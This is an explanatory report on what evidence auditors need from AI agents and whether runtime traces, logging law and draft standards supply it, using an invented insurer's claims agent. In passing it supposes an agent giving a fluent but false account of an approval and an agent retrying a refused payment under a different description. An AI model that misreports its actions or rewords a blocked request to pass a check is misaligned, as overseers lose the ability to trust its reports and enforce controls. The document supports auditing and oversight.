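# Audit Trails for AI Systems: What Evidence an Auditor Needs and Whether Runtime Traces Can Provide It

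## Audits, logs and traces

An audit trail is a set of records that lets someone outside a decision later establish what happened, who authorised it and whether it complied with the rules. Such records have become more important because AI agents can take actions such as paying a bill or deleting a file. An agent is an AI system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, query a database or use an outside service. Most AI systems in use already produce runtime traces, detailed records of their own running that engineers collect to find faults. Nobody designed these traces for auditors, and how far they can serve as an audit trail depends on what an auditor has to prove.

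In accounting, an audit trail is the documentation of individual transactions behind the totals in a ledger, which lets a reader trace any figure back to its origins. Computer security adopted the term for chronological records of activity on a machine. The process that writes these records runs with special privileges, so that ordinary users cannot stop it or edit its output. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor readings and internal status to help investigators discover why a robot caused an accident. Miles Brundage and colleagues applied the same idea to AI in general in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They described an audit trail as a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and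 potentially in its design and testing. They considered the mechanism immature for AI and urged standards bodies to write requirements for safety-critical uses. Many industries, including nuclear power, already required a functional safety standard, IEC 61508, but AI had no counterpart. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records a social robot's sensor data, actuator data and control decisions, for use after accidents and near misses.

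The example used throughout is invented. An insurer runs an agent that handles 40,000 claims a month. For each claim, the agent reads the customer's policy documents, has a second agent assess the damage, and pays through an outside vendor. The insurer requires a human to approve any payment above 1,000 euros. The agent paid 4,200 euros on one claim, and the customer's file contains no approval.

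Perhaps nobody approved the payment, or a claims manager approved it in an email that never reached the file, or somebody deleted the approval afterwards. The insurer would respond very differently in each case, but nobody can tell from the file alone which one happened.

### Who audits, and what they ask

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented way of gathering objective evidence and judging from it how far an organisation meets a set of requirements, called the audit criteria. These can come from laws, contracts, industry standards or the organisation's own policies. For the disputed claim, the criterion is the 1,000-euro rule. Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified. A manager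 who says "I'm sure I approved that one" has made a statement of fact, but an auditor can make little use of it until there is something to check it against.

An internal auditor works for the insurer, or on its behalf. The *State of the Standards Survey* from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, describes the job's purpose as providing the board and management with independent, risk-based assurance and advice. An internal auditor would therefore look past the single payment to the rule, and ask how many payments above 1,000 euros lack an approval and why nobody noticed. The insurer might also send auditors to its payment vendor. ISO calls this a second-party audit, because a customer with an interest of its own conducts it.

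External auditors in the everyday sense come from independent firms, and people who do not run the company rely on their opinion. The most familiar kind examines financial statements. For companies under the American audit regime, *AS 1000* (2024), a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets the objective as reasonable assurance that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is high but short of certainty. A sum of 4,200 euros would hardly matter in an insurer's accounts, but a payment system that lets an agent skip approval might well matter. Where the audit covers a company's internal controls over its financial reporting, the auditor must also look for material weaknesses in those controls.

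ISO classifies regulators' audits as external too, but regulators use legal criteria and reach findings of compliance or non-compliance. A regulator would check whether the insurer had met its legal duties in paying this claim, and would probably ask for the same proof for other claims picked at random.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) takes three questions for incident investigators from established practice in aviation, the railways and healthcare: what happened, why it happened, and what must change to prevent a recurrence. Investigators in those fields usually keep their work separate from assigning blame or liability. In aviation, the information collected in a major investigation may be used only to improve safety, and organisations apply similar rules internally so that staff will speak openly. This separation matters for audit trails because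 they contain names. If a claims manager approved a payment with little scrutiny, an investigator can use the manager's name to trace the mistake to a confusing approval screen, while a regulator may use it to establish fault. Investigators also rely on much more than recordings. After an air accident, they read the thousands of measurements from a flight recorder alongside company documents and interviews with pilots and maintenance engineers.

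All of these people depend on the evidence the system leaves. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "auditing" only for reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, and call a system "auditable" if it produces and preserves enough of that evidence. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied and to assign responsibility if it did not, and they argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. For example, a better auditor would not help much if the insurer's software never recorded approvals.

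### How a trace works

A log is a list of events that a computer system records as they occur, typically one line per event with the time. Logs are hard to follow when a system handles many requests at once, because lines about different requests are interleaved and lines about a single request may be on several machines.

A trace is the linked record of the steps a system took to handle one request. Each timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, is a span. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a widely used format for traces. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a trace as, roughly, a collection of structured logs with context and hierarchy added. The simplified trace below, from the invented insurer, covers an ordinary claim of 640 euros, which needs no approval. Times are in seconds from the claim's arrival.

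```
trace c41e

span  parent  start    end   step
01    none      0.0   14.2   handle claim
02    01        0.1    2.3   ├─ model call: plan the steps
03    01        2.4    2.9   ├─ tool call: fetch policy documents
04    01        3.0    9.6   ├─ second agent: assess the damage
05    04        3.1    3.8   │  ├─ tool call: open photographs
06    04        3.9    9.5   │  └─ model call: estimate repair cost
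07    01        9.7   11.8   ├─ model call: decide the payment
08    01       11.9   14.1   └─ tool call: pay 640 euros via vendor
```

All eight spans carry the same trace identifier, c41e, so software can tell that they belong together even if the two agents run on different machines. Each span also has its own identifier and, except for the root span, the identifier of its parent. According to OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, the spans define the trace implicitly, so the tree itself doesn't need to be stored. A program that displays traces builds it by gathering every span marked c41e and placing each one under its parent. The drawback for an auditor is that if span 08 is lost, the other seven still form a complete-looking tree, and nothing in it shows that the payment span is missing.

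The tree can extend across machines only if each caller passes the trace identifier with its request, which engineers call context propagation. If the payment vendor accepts the identifier and shares its own spans, the insurer can follow the payment into the vendor's systems. Otherwise the trace stops at span 08, which records the request the insurer sent and the answer it received.

Delays can also split a task across traces. If a request for approval sits in a manager's queue overnight, the payment that follows in the morning may well start a new trace. OpenTelemetry provides span links to connect traces in such cases, but they are optional. The 4,200-euro claim could therefore have one trace that ends with a request for approval and another that begins with a payment, with no recorded connection between them.

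### From finding faults to convincing a sceptic

Observability is the ability to work out what a running system is doing from the data it produces. Traces are very useful for this. An engineer investigating slow claims can quickly see that the second agent took 6.6 of the 14.2 seconds above, and that a single model call took 5.6 of them.

The design of tracing systems follows from that use. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (2010) describes the system Google built for its own services. Its engineers wanted a tool that would barely slow the services down, that application programmers could ignore, and that Google could deploy almost everywhere. They considered sampling, or keeping only a fraction of the traces, one of the reasons it succeeded. Sampling works well for engineers because a fault worth fixing will usually recur, so a small share of the traces will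 catch it. But the 4,200-euro payment happened only once. If the insurer keeps one trace in a hundred, chosen at random, it keeps about 400 a month, and there is a 99% chance that the trace for this claim is not among them.

Engineers can also tolerate small errors in traces. In the sample trace OpenTelemetry uses to teach its format, one child span ends four hours after its parent, although the parent lasts less than a millisecond. This is almost certainly a typo, and it doesn't matter to someone learning the format. In a payment dispute, a four-hour error could change whether the approval appears to come before or after the money left.

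The biggest difference, though, is trust. The insurer's engineers chose what to record and they control the storage. If they can't explain a trace, they can add more recording and wait for the fault to return. An auditor arrives after the event and has to rely on records that the organisation under examination selected, kept and could have edited. The PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, so an auditor cannot accept the insurer's trace on the insurer's word, but has no grounds for rejecting it either. The auditor needs protection against undetected editing, or evidence from outside the insurer's control to compare with the trace, such as the vendor's own record of the payment.

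An agent's account of its own actions also needs checking. If someone asks the insurer's agent why it paid 4,200 euros, it will produce a fluent answer, which may well mention an approval whether or not one was given. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends treating an agent's narrative as a claim to test. For audits assisted by a language model, it proposes that conventional deterministic software produce the evidence, that the model draft findings only from records it cannot change, and that a human sign off.

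Better observability might be enough for an audit, since the trace format lets developers attach an approver's name to a span and tracing tools already define detailed span types for agents. Nian and colleagues object that a dashboard can display prompts and tool names and still omit approvals, the caller's identity and any guarantee that the records are intact. They conclude that observability tools leave responsibility and the integrity of evidence entirely unaddressed. This seems a little sweeping, since it relies on a single 2024 survey of seventeen tools and the researchers examined no commercial deployments. But *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in existing agent logs, which researchers replayed through an automated rule-checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for rules that depend on earlier events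 the checker could only flag risky types of action. OpenTelemetry's spans do include times, but developers decide whether to record approvals in them.

A fuller trace still has to be interpreted. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that a tool can make every event visible and still leave the reviewer to work out which actions and checks matter for a particular conclusion. The engineer who built the system may already know which ones matter, but an outsider will not.

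A full audit trail also records decisions that people make outside the running system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that connects technical events with their owners, approvals, waivers and limits on use. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which model version and prompt templates were in use, who approved the deployment and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. According to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many current deployments.

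Nian and colleagues object that this scheme covers the model's life cycle, from training to deployment and monitoring, but not what an agent does at run time, such as calling tools, retrying and delegating to other agents. The insurer's auditor needs both kinds of record. A trace may show that the agent called the payment vendor at a certain second and requested 4,200 euros. The auditor may have to look elsewhere to find out who released that version of the agent, with what payment limit, and whether a manager approved this claim.

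## What the evidence must show

Suppose the insurer's auditor obtains a trace of the 4,200-euro payment, a forwarded email in which a claims manager appears to approve it, and a statement from the payment vendor. Whether this evidence is enough depends on the standard of proof, which financial auditors have set out in writing. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), which national regulators adopt with local changes. Audits under the American regime follow the PCAOB's *AS 1105*. Both standards concern financial statements and do not bind a regulator or an internal auditor investigating a claim. Their reasoning still applies because anyone auditing the insurer has to work largely from records the insurer made.

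### Enough evidence, and good enough

Both standards require evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. The auditor needs more evidence where the risk of error is higher and less where the evidence is better, but more evidence does not make up for poor quality.

Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the point at issue, and it can depend on where a test starts. *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the Financial Reporting Council's British version of the standard, uses the example of money a company owes. An auditor who suspects the company of overstating its debts can check the debts it has recorded. An auditor who suspects it of leaving debts out has to look at later payments or suppliers' statements, because the missing debts won't be among the recorded ones. The same applies to the insurer. The auditor can find unapproved payments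 by starting from the logged payments and looking for an approval for each one, but has to start from the vendor's list to find payments that were never logged.

Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. Both standards rank evidence from a knowledgeable outsider above evidence from inside the company, direct evidence above indirect, and originals above copies. Internal records carry more weight if the company has effective controls over them. ISA 500 also ranks documents above oral accounts. The FRC text says these generalisations have important exceptions, for example where an independent source is not knowledgeable. The payment vendor can confirm that 4,200 euros left the insurer's account, but it probably knows nothing about the approval. The claims manager knows about the approval, but under both standards an auditor ordinarily cannot conclude that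 a control worked just from asking staff.

A trace has no obvious original. Software exports the spans and may convert them before storage, and a display program later assembles them into a tree. According to the PCAOB standard, the reliability of converted documents depends on the controls over their conversion and maintenance. An auditor who relies on a trace would therefore need to examine the software that handled it.

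### Records the insurer made or passed on

Because a trace is information produced by the audited company, both standards require the auditor to evaluate whether it is accurate and complete, and whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. To check accuracy, the auditor could compare the amount in the payment span with the vendor's figure. A span that recorded only "payment sent" might be accurate but would lack the amount needed to apply a 1,000-euro rule. The PCAOB also lets the auditor test the controls over the information instead of the information itself. For a log, these would include controls over who can change the logging software or edit its database.

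If the vendor's statement reaches the auditor through the insurer, the insurer could have altered it. A recent addition to AS 1105 requires the auditor to understand where electronic information of this kind came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor must then test whether the company modified it, or test the controls over its handling. The addition applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so for a company whose fiscal year is the calendar year, it first applies to the 2026 audit. The auditor could also ask the vendor to confirm the payment directly to the auditor.

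The Irish version of the standard, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), notes that some electronic information may be irretrievable after a certain period, so the auditor may have to ask the company to keep it. If the insurer deletes traces after 30 days, most of them will be gone when an auditor arrives at the end of the year. When two sources conflict, both standards require the auditor to do the further work needed to resolve the conflict. If an email approves a payment at 10:02 but the trace shows the payment at 09:58, the auditor must investigate the discrepancy.

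ISA 500 is under revision. The existing text dates from a general redrafting in 2008, with amendments in 2018, according to the IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2022). The 2022 draft never took effect. The board issued a new one in August 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for a final standard, so the existing ISA 500 still applies. The new draft would update the definition of audit evidence and strengthen the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. The board prefers principles to technology-specific rules, according to its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), so auditors should probably not expect a special rule for AI traces.

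### A verdict in five parts

The accounting standards set the quality of evidence, but they leave open which facts about an agent's run the evidence has to establish. Nian and colleagues propose a list. They argue that a defensible audit of an agent ends in a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it occurred, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is how the supporting record is protected against alteration. For the disputed claim, s is the payment of 4,200 euros, and c includes any request for approval and any earlier attempt to pay. ν is whether the payment complied with the 1,000-euro rule. r is the chain from the vendor's service back through the agent to the people behind it. As for σ, the record might have no protection if the insurer's engineers can edit the database.

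The researchers define two measures for each part.

| Part | Main measure | Companion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all | Share of the necessary details that survive for those actions |
| Context | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows | Total length of the phases it misses, in steps or in time |
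| Compliance | Share of rules that the record can settle | Delay between a breach and the moment the record could reveal it |
| Responsibility | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them | Average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Integrity | Strength of protection, from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed | Time needed to verify the whole record |

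A log that lists every payment but omits every amount would score full marks for actions recorded and very low marks for detail. A log that shows nine in ten phases may have missed a single step or a thousand. Context can also change how an action looks. If the agent's first attempt to pay was refused and it tried again with a different description, the successful payment would seem routine on its own. A simple chain of responsibility may not be enough for the insurer, because the second agent's damage estimate influenced the amount, although that agent did not order the payment. For joint causes like this, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network of the components that influenced one another.

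They call a run auditable if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds suited to the deployment. The other three (delay, average chain length and verification time) describe the quality and burden of an audit, not whether one is possible. A high score on one measure cannot offset a low score on another, which seems right. But the paper gives no guidance on setting the thresholds, and percentages can mislead. If the insurer has twenty rules and its records can show whether nineteen were followed, it scores 95% for compliance, even if the remaining rule is an important one, such as the rule about approvals.

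An auditor also cannot calculate several of the measures in a real dispute. The share of actions recorded is the number of relevant actions in the record divided by the number that took place, and an auditor who has only the record does not know how many took place. Developers can calculate it in a test where they control everything that happens. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their measure of context cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one the system failed to record. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

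### Whether five is the right number

The argument for requiring all five parts is that each can fail while the others hold. A log might contain everything an auditor needs and still be open to undetected editing, or it might show a clear breach without showing who caused it. The argument is convincing for integrity and responsibility but less so for action and context, because Nian and colleagues count approvals both as actions and as phases, so one missing approval can lower both scores. Compliance is not fully separate either, as they accept that it relies on action and context. If the log omits the amount of a payment, nobody can apply the 1,000-euro rule to it. A regulator who wanted to know only whether the insurer kept the rule could also do without the responsibility part. The argument therefore shows only that all five parts are necessary for a verdict as the researchers defined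 it.

They argue that a sixth part is unnecessary because every candidate either falls under one of the five or is a constraint on how to design an audit. Timeliness falls under the delay in revealing a breach, and interpretability falls largely under the detail of the records. Privacy is a constraint, since it limits what an organisation may collect but is not something an audit has to establish. They offer no formal proof, and concede that agents with physical effects or real-time safety constraints might need more than these five.

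Accuracy looks like a stronger candidate. The measure of detail counts the fields that survive, whether or not their contents are true, and the integrity scale covers tampering with the record. Suppose the insurer's software wrote "approved by manager" whenever a request for approval timed out. The log could then get full marks on every part of the framework while containing a signed record of an approval that nobody gave. The accounting standards avoid this gap because they call for evidence of accuracy as well as completeness. Perhaps one could extend integrity to cover accuracy, but the scale would need rebuilding, since none of its four levels tests whether an entry was true when the software wrote it.

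The framework is also untested as a whole. The researchers used their own tools to test a runtime gate and run experiments on recovering lost information, but they have not done a complete audit of any deployed system.

### Rules the record cannot decide

The paper's most useful idea is probably its treatment of compliance. An auditor who checks a rule against a record can find that the agent kept the rule, that the agent broke it, or that the rule is undecidable, meaning that the record cannot show which. Nian and colleagues apply this only to rules that a machine can check, such as "a payment above 1,000 euros requires prior human approval", and not to rules such as "treat customers fairly".

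Each rule has a set of required fields. For the approval rule, these would be the amount, the time of payment, the identity of a human approver, the time of approval, and a claim number that ties the approval to the payment. The paper's one proposition is that a rule is undecidable from a record if a required field is missing from every step that could bear on the rule. The proof is that an auditor needs every required field to decide the rule and can only pool the fields recovered from the relevant steps, so a field missing from all of those steps is also missing from the pool.

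Recording more events does not make up for a missing field. Suppose the insurer's log format has no field for an approver. At eight spans a claim, 40,000 claims a month produce 320,000 spans, but together they cannot show that the insurer followed the rule for the 4,200-euro payment. Adding an approver field would help, but only for future payments. The researchers themselves say the result is not deep, but it is a good reason to decide what a log should contain before considering its volume.

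As stated, the proposition is slightly too strict, because it treats the required fields as fixed. It would be better to ask which fields each case requires. The 640-euro claim complied with the approval rule whatever the log omits about approvals, because the rule doesn't apply to that amount. If the auditor could establish that the only approval came after the payment, that would prove a breach even without the approver's name. At 4,200 euros the rule clearly applies, so the auditor needs evidence of the approval.

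The meaning of the empty file then depends on how the insurer handles approvals. If managers can approve payments only through a screen that always creates a record, and the auditor has tested both the screen and the completeness of its records, a missing approval is good evidence of a breach. If managers can also approve by email, the auditor cannot tell from the file alone whether the agent kept the rule, and has to widen the search. An authentic email sent before the payment would show that the agent kept the rule, unless the rule requires approval through the official system. Signs of a deletion would show that the file is unreliable, but not what the deleted entry contained.

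An undecidable rule can still lead to a finding against the insurer. If the insurer's own policy requires it to keep every approval, it broke that policy by losing this one, even if a manager approved the payment. Under ISA 500, missing information can also itself be evidence, as when managers refuse to put a statement in writing. But a regulator who finds no approval on file cannot conclude from that alone that the insurer paid without approval.

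### One payment and all payments

Even with a firm verdict on the 4,200-euro payment, the auditor would know very little about the insurer's other payments. Suppose that 2,000 of the month's 40,000 claims led to payments above 1,000 euros. To reach a conclusion about all 2,000, the auditor can examine every one or draw a representative audit sample. Both standards also allow auditors to select specific items, such as the largest payments or those that look suspicious, but auditors cannot extend the results to the rest. The disputed payment is one of these specific items because a problem brought it to attention.

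The size of the audit sample follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of payments above 1,000 euros that lack approval, and let the auditor draw n of them at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being in order, so the probability that all n are in order is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the auditor needs a sample so large that, if the rate really were p, a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time:

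(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Claim about the failure rate | ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 58.4 | 59 |
| Below 1% | 298.1 | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

The required sample size is approximately 3 divided by p. The 95% means that if 5% or more of the payments lacked approval, a sample of 59 would contain no unapproved payments less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 5%.

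A single unapproved payment among the 59 defeats the claim. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 cases to support the same claim, and the auditor should choose the plan before looking at any results. The auditor should also decide in advance how to treat undecidable cases. It is safer to count each as a failure than to drop them, because dropping them limits the conclusion to payments with good records, which may well be the ones that staff handled most carefully.

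The auditor must also draw the sample from claims involving payments above 1,000 euros, because 59 claims picked from all 40,000 would include only about three of them. The result holds only for the period sampled, because a new version of the agent could behave differently the following month.

For the strictest claim in the table, the formula gives a sample larger than the month's 2,000 payments because it assumes a very large set. Among 2,000 payments, a failure rate of 0.1% means two unapproved ones, and the auditor would have to examine 1,553 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Examining them all would be simpler. The PCAOB standard lists effective automation as one situation in which an auditor might do so, although full examination is unlikely for tests of controls, according to the FRC text. If the insurer records amounts and approvals in a form that software can read, a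 program could check every payment against the rule. The auditor could then use sampling only for questions of judgement, such as whether managers had read the claims they approved.

All of this fails if the list of payments is incomplete. Suppose the vendor made 2,150 payments above 1,000 euros. The insurer's log contains 2,000 of them, all approved, and the other 150 went through a faulty route that skipped both the approval and the log. The true failure rate is about 7%, but the auditor would find no failures in a sample of 59 or 299 logged payments, or even in all 2,000. The FRC text warns of this situation, where an auditor tests payments for authorisation but the set of payments is incomplete.

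More generally, suppose a share m of the payments is missing from the list and the auditor has shown that the failure rate among listed payments is below p. In the worst case every missing payment is a failure, so the auditor can say only that the overall rate is below m + (1 − m)p. If 7% are missing and p is 1%, this bound is about 8%. To show that the overall rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would first need evidence that fewer than one payment in a thousand is missing. That evidence has to come from outside the log, for instance from matching the log against the vendor's payments.

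Losing traces at random does less damage. If the insurer keeps one trace in a hundred at random, the 20 or so left from a month's large payments are still a fair sample, and about three months of them would supply the 59 cases.

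## What the law requires to be recorded, kept and disclosed

An auditor can test only the records that an organisation has kept, and the law affects which ones those are. Some laws require an organisation to record events and keep the records, while others require it to collect little data and delete it promptly. In the European Union, the main law on AI systems' logs is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It places duties on an AI system's provider (the organisation that supplies it) and deployer (the organisation that uses it). A company that builds a system for its own use can be both.

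The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life or health insurance. The invented insurer's claims agent assesses damage and pays for repairs. Annex III does not list those uses, so the duties probably do not cover the 4,200-euro payment. They would apply if the insurer used a similar agent to set health insurance premiums.

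### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after the system goes on the market, and supporting the deployer's monitoring during use. These purposes do not include settling a dispute about a single decision. A provider could arguably comply by logging errors, unusual inputs and changes of model version, without recording who approved anything.

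The Act specifies log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The log must record at least when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The last field reflects Article 14(5), which generally bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

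Even with these fields, an auditor could not tell whether a deployer had obeyed the two-person rule. Two names in a log show who took part, but not whether both people confirmed the match, worked separately, or finished before anyone acted on it. The minimum record also covers input data only for searches that produced a match, so an auditor could look for false matches but not for people the system failed to recognise. This omission does protect the privacy of unmatched passers-by, because the deployer need not keep their images.

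Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions, including insurers, keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archived copy of the Act, shows that Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation available for ten years. An auditor who arrives in the system's third year might therefore find a full description of how it was supposed to log but no logs from its first two years.

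Organisations only have to keep logs under their control, which matters for agents because several companies often handle one request. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen explains that providers and deployers share the duty, and each keeps the logs it controls. Suppose the insurer's pricing agent calls a language model that another company runs. The insurer would have to keep its own record of each call, but it could not keep the model company's internal logs. If the model company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the pricing system, Articles 19 and 26 do not require it to keep those logs either.

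Outside the biometric case, Article 12 of the Act prescribes no record format, list of fields or timestamp precision. The logging articles also do not require logs to be protected against alteration. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but this does not cover the insurer's own authorised engineers. Operators face fines for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which may deter falsification but does not help anyone detect it.

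It is not entirely clear whether a deployer must leave logging switched on. Article 12 requires that the system be able to log events, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the logs the system has generated. A deployer that disabled logging could argue that it had no logs to keep, though it would probably be breaching its separate duties to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system.

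*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading of Article 12, under which logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough where people and AI share a decision. It reasons that many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised, as with the insurer's missing approval. The paper proposes recording, among other things, when authority passes between a person and the system, when a human reviews the system's work, and who owns the final decision. This interpretation of the law is untested. The paper illustrates its scheme with an invented hiring process and one real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal in 2024 held the airline responsible for wrong advice its chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so the claim did not depend on the airline's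 logs.

A company may also keep its logs but be unable to produce them. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but many cannot prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates shortly before the previous start date of 2 August 2026, which many guides still give. The stated reasons were delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The logging duties themselves seem unchanged. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, none of which concerns what to log or how long to keep it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's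 *Article 12* shows the new dates above the original wording.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

This exemption will be awkward to apply to agents. Suppose the insurer puts its pricing agent into service in November 2027 and replaces its language model the following March. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. But a system that predates the duties may never have had such an assessment, so there may be no plan to compare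 the new model with. The insurer would also need dated records of each version to show that it still qualified for the exemption from logging.

The amendment lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19, among others, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It also moves machinery into a separate regime, whose rules must reflect the Act's logging requirements by August 2028.

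### The draft logging standards

Because Article 12 is general, providers will probably look to technical standards for the details. Two standards on AI system logging are forthcoming, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European standard connects it to the Act. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

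Neither standard is finished. Voting on the draft listed in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and the European catalogue entry in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still lists it as a final draft. The European standard is further behind. Its enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, ran from 28 May to 27 July 2026, according to the Serbian listing in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The British listing in BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) marks it as "Published", but the published document is a draft for comment.

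VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German association of electrical engineers, summarises the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the German standards institute, gives the draft's detailed contents. Clause 5 sets general requirements, including security and privacy. Under Clause 6, on design, log entries should connect to the system's design decisions and data flows so that an outsider can audit its behaviour. Clause 6 also has a subclause on monitoring the logging component itself for anomalies, which could help an auditor tell whether a gap in the log means that nothing happened or that logging failed.

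Clause 7 lists the events that should cause the system to write an entry. Some occur in ordinary operation, such as a software error, an extreme input value, a user's request or the result of that request. Automated monitoring detects others, including signs of an attack, unwanted bias, inputs of a kind the system was not built for, and drift in the model's behaviour. The rest come from human oversight, such as an operator stepping in.

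Clause 8 divides the contents of a log entry into required and recommended items. According to VDE, entries cover error codes and their severity, the failed operation, any retries and fallbacks, and whether the system notified or escalated to a person. They also include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. Clause 9 covers storage and access. Organisations should keep logs long term only where legal or regulatory purposes require it, back them up securely, and set rules on who may read, write or delete them. Outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and later delete them. An annex offers a sample data structure, but the standard does not require a fixed format.

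Much of this is better suited to diagnosing faults than to checking whether an action was authorised. An agent that pays 4,200 euros without approval may produce no error, no retry and no strange input. A manager's approval might count as human oversight and be logged, but a missing approval does not trigger an entry. The insurer could close this gap by requiring an entry for every payment, with a mandatory field that names the approver or states that there was none. The draft appears to allow such a rule but not require it.

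An earlier draft of prEN 18229-1 stayed closer to the Act, according to VDE. It covered how to choose events through risk management, which logs the provider and the deployer need for monitoring, what to put in the instructions for use, and the special fields for remote biometric identification. If the final version keeps that approach, providers will still have to decide which events matter, so two companies could follow the same standard and leave an auditor with very different records.

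### Older rules that specify more

Two older American regimes are far more exact about protecting records, although neither mentions AI. The first, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1997 and applies to electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, such as test results for a batch of medicine. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that log the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, so if an analyst corrects a reading from 9.1 to 9.7, both numbers stay on file. Companies must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record and let the agency review and copy it.

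Part 11 also requires signed electronic records to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. On the insurer's approval screen, a similar rule would separate "I have read this claim" from "I authorise this payment". The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means. In 2003 guidance, however, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing several parts of the regulation, including the audit trail requirement, while still enforcing the underlying rules on which records companies must keep.

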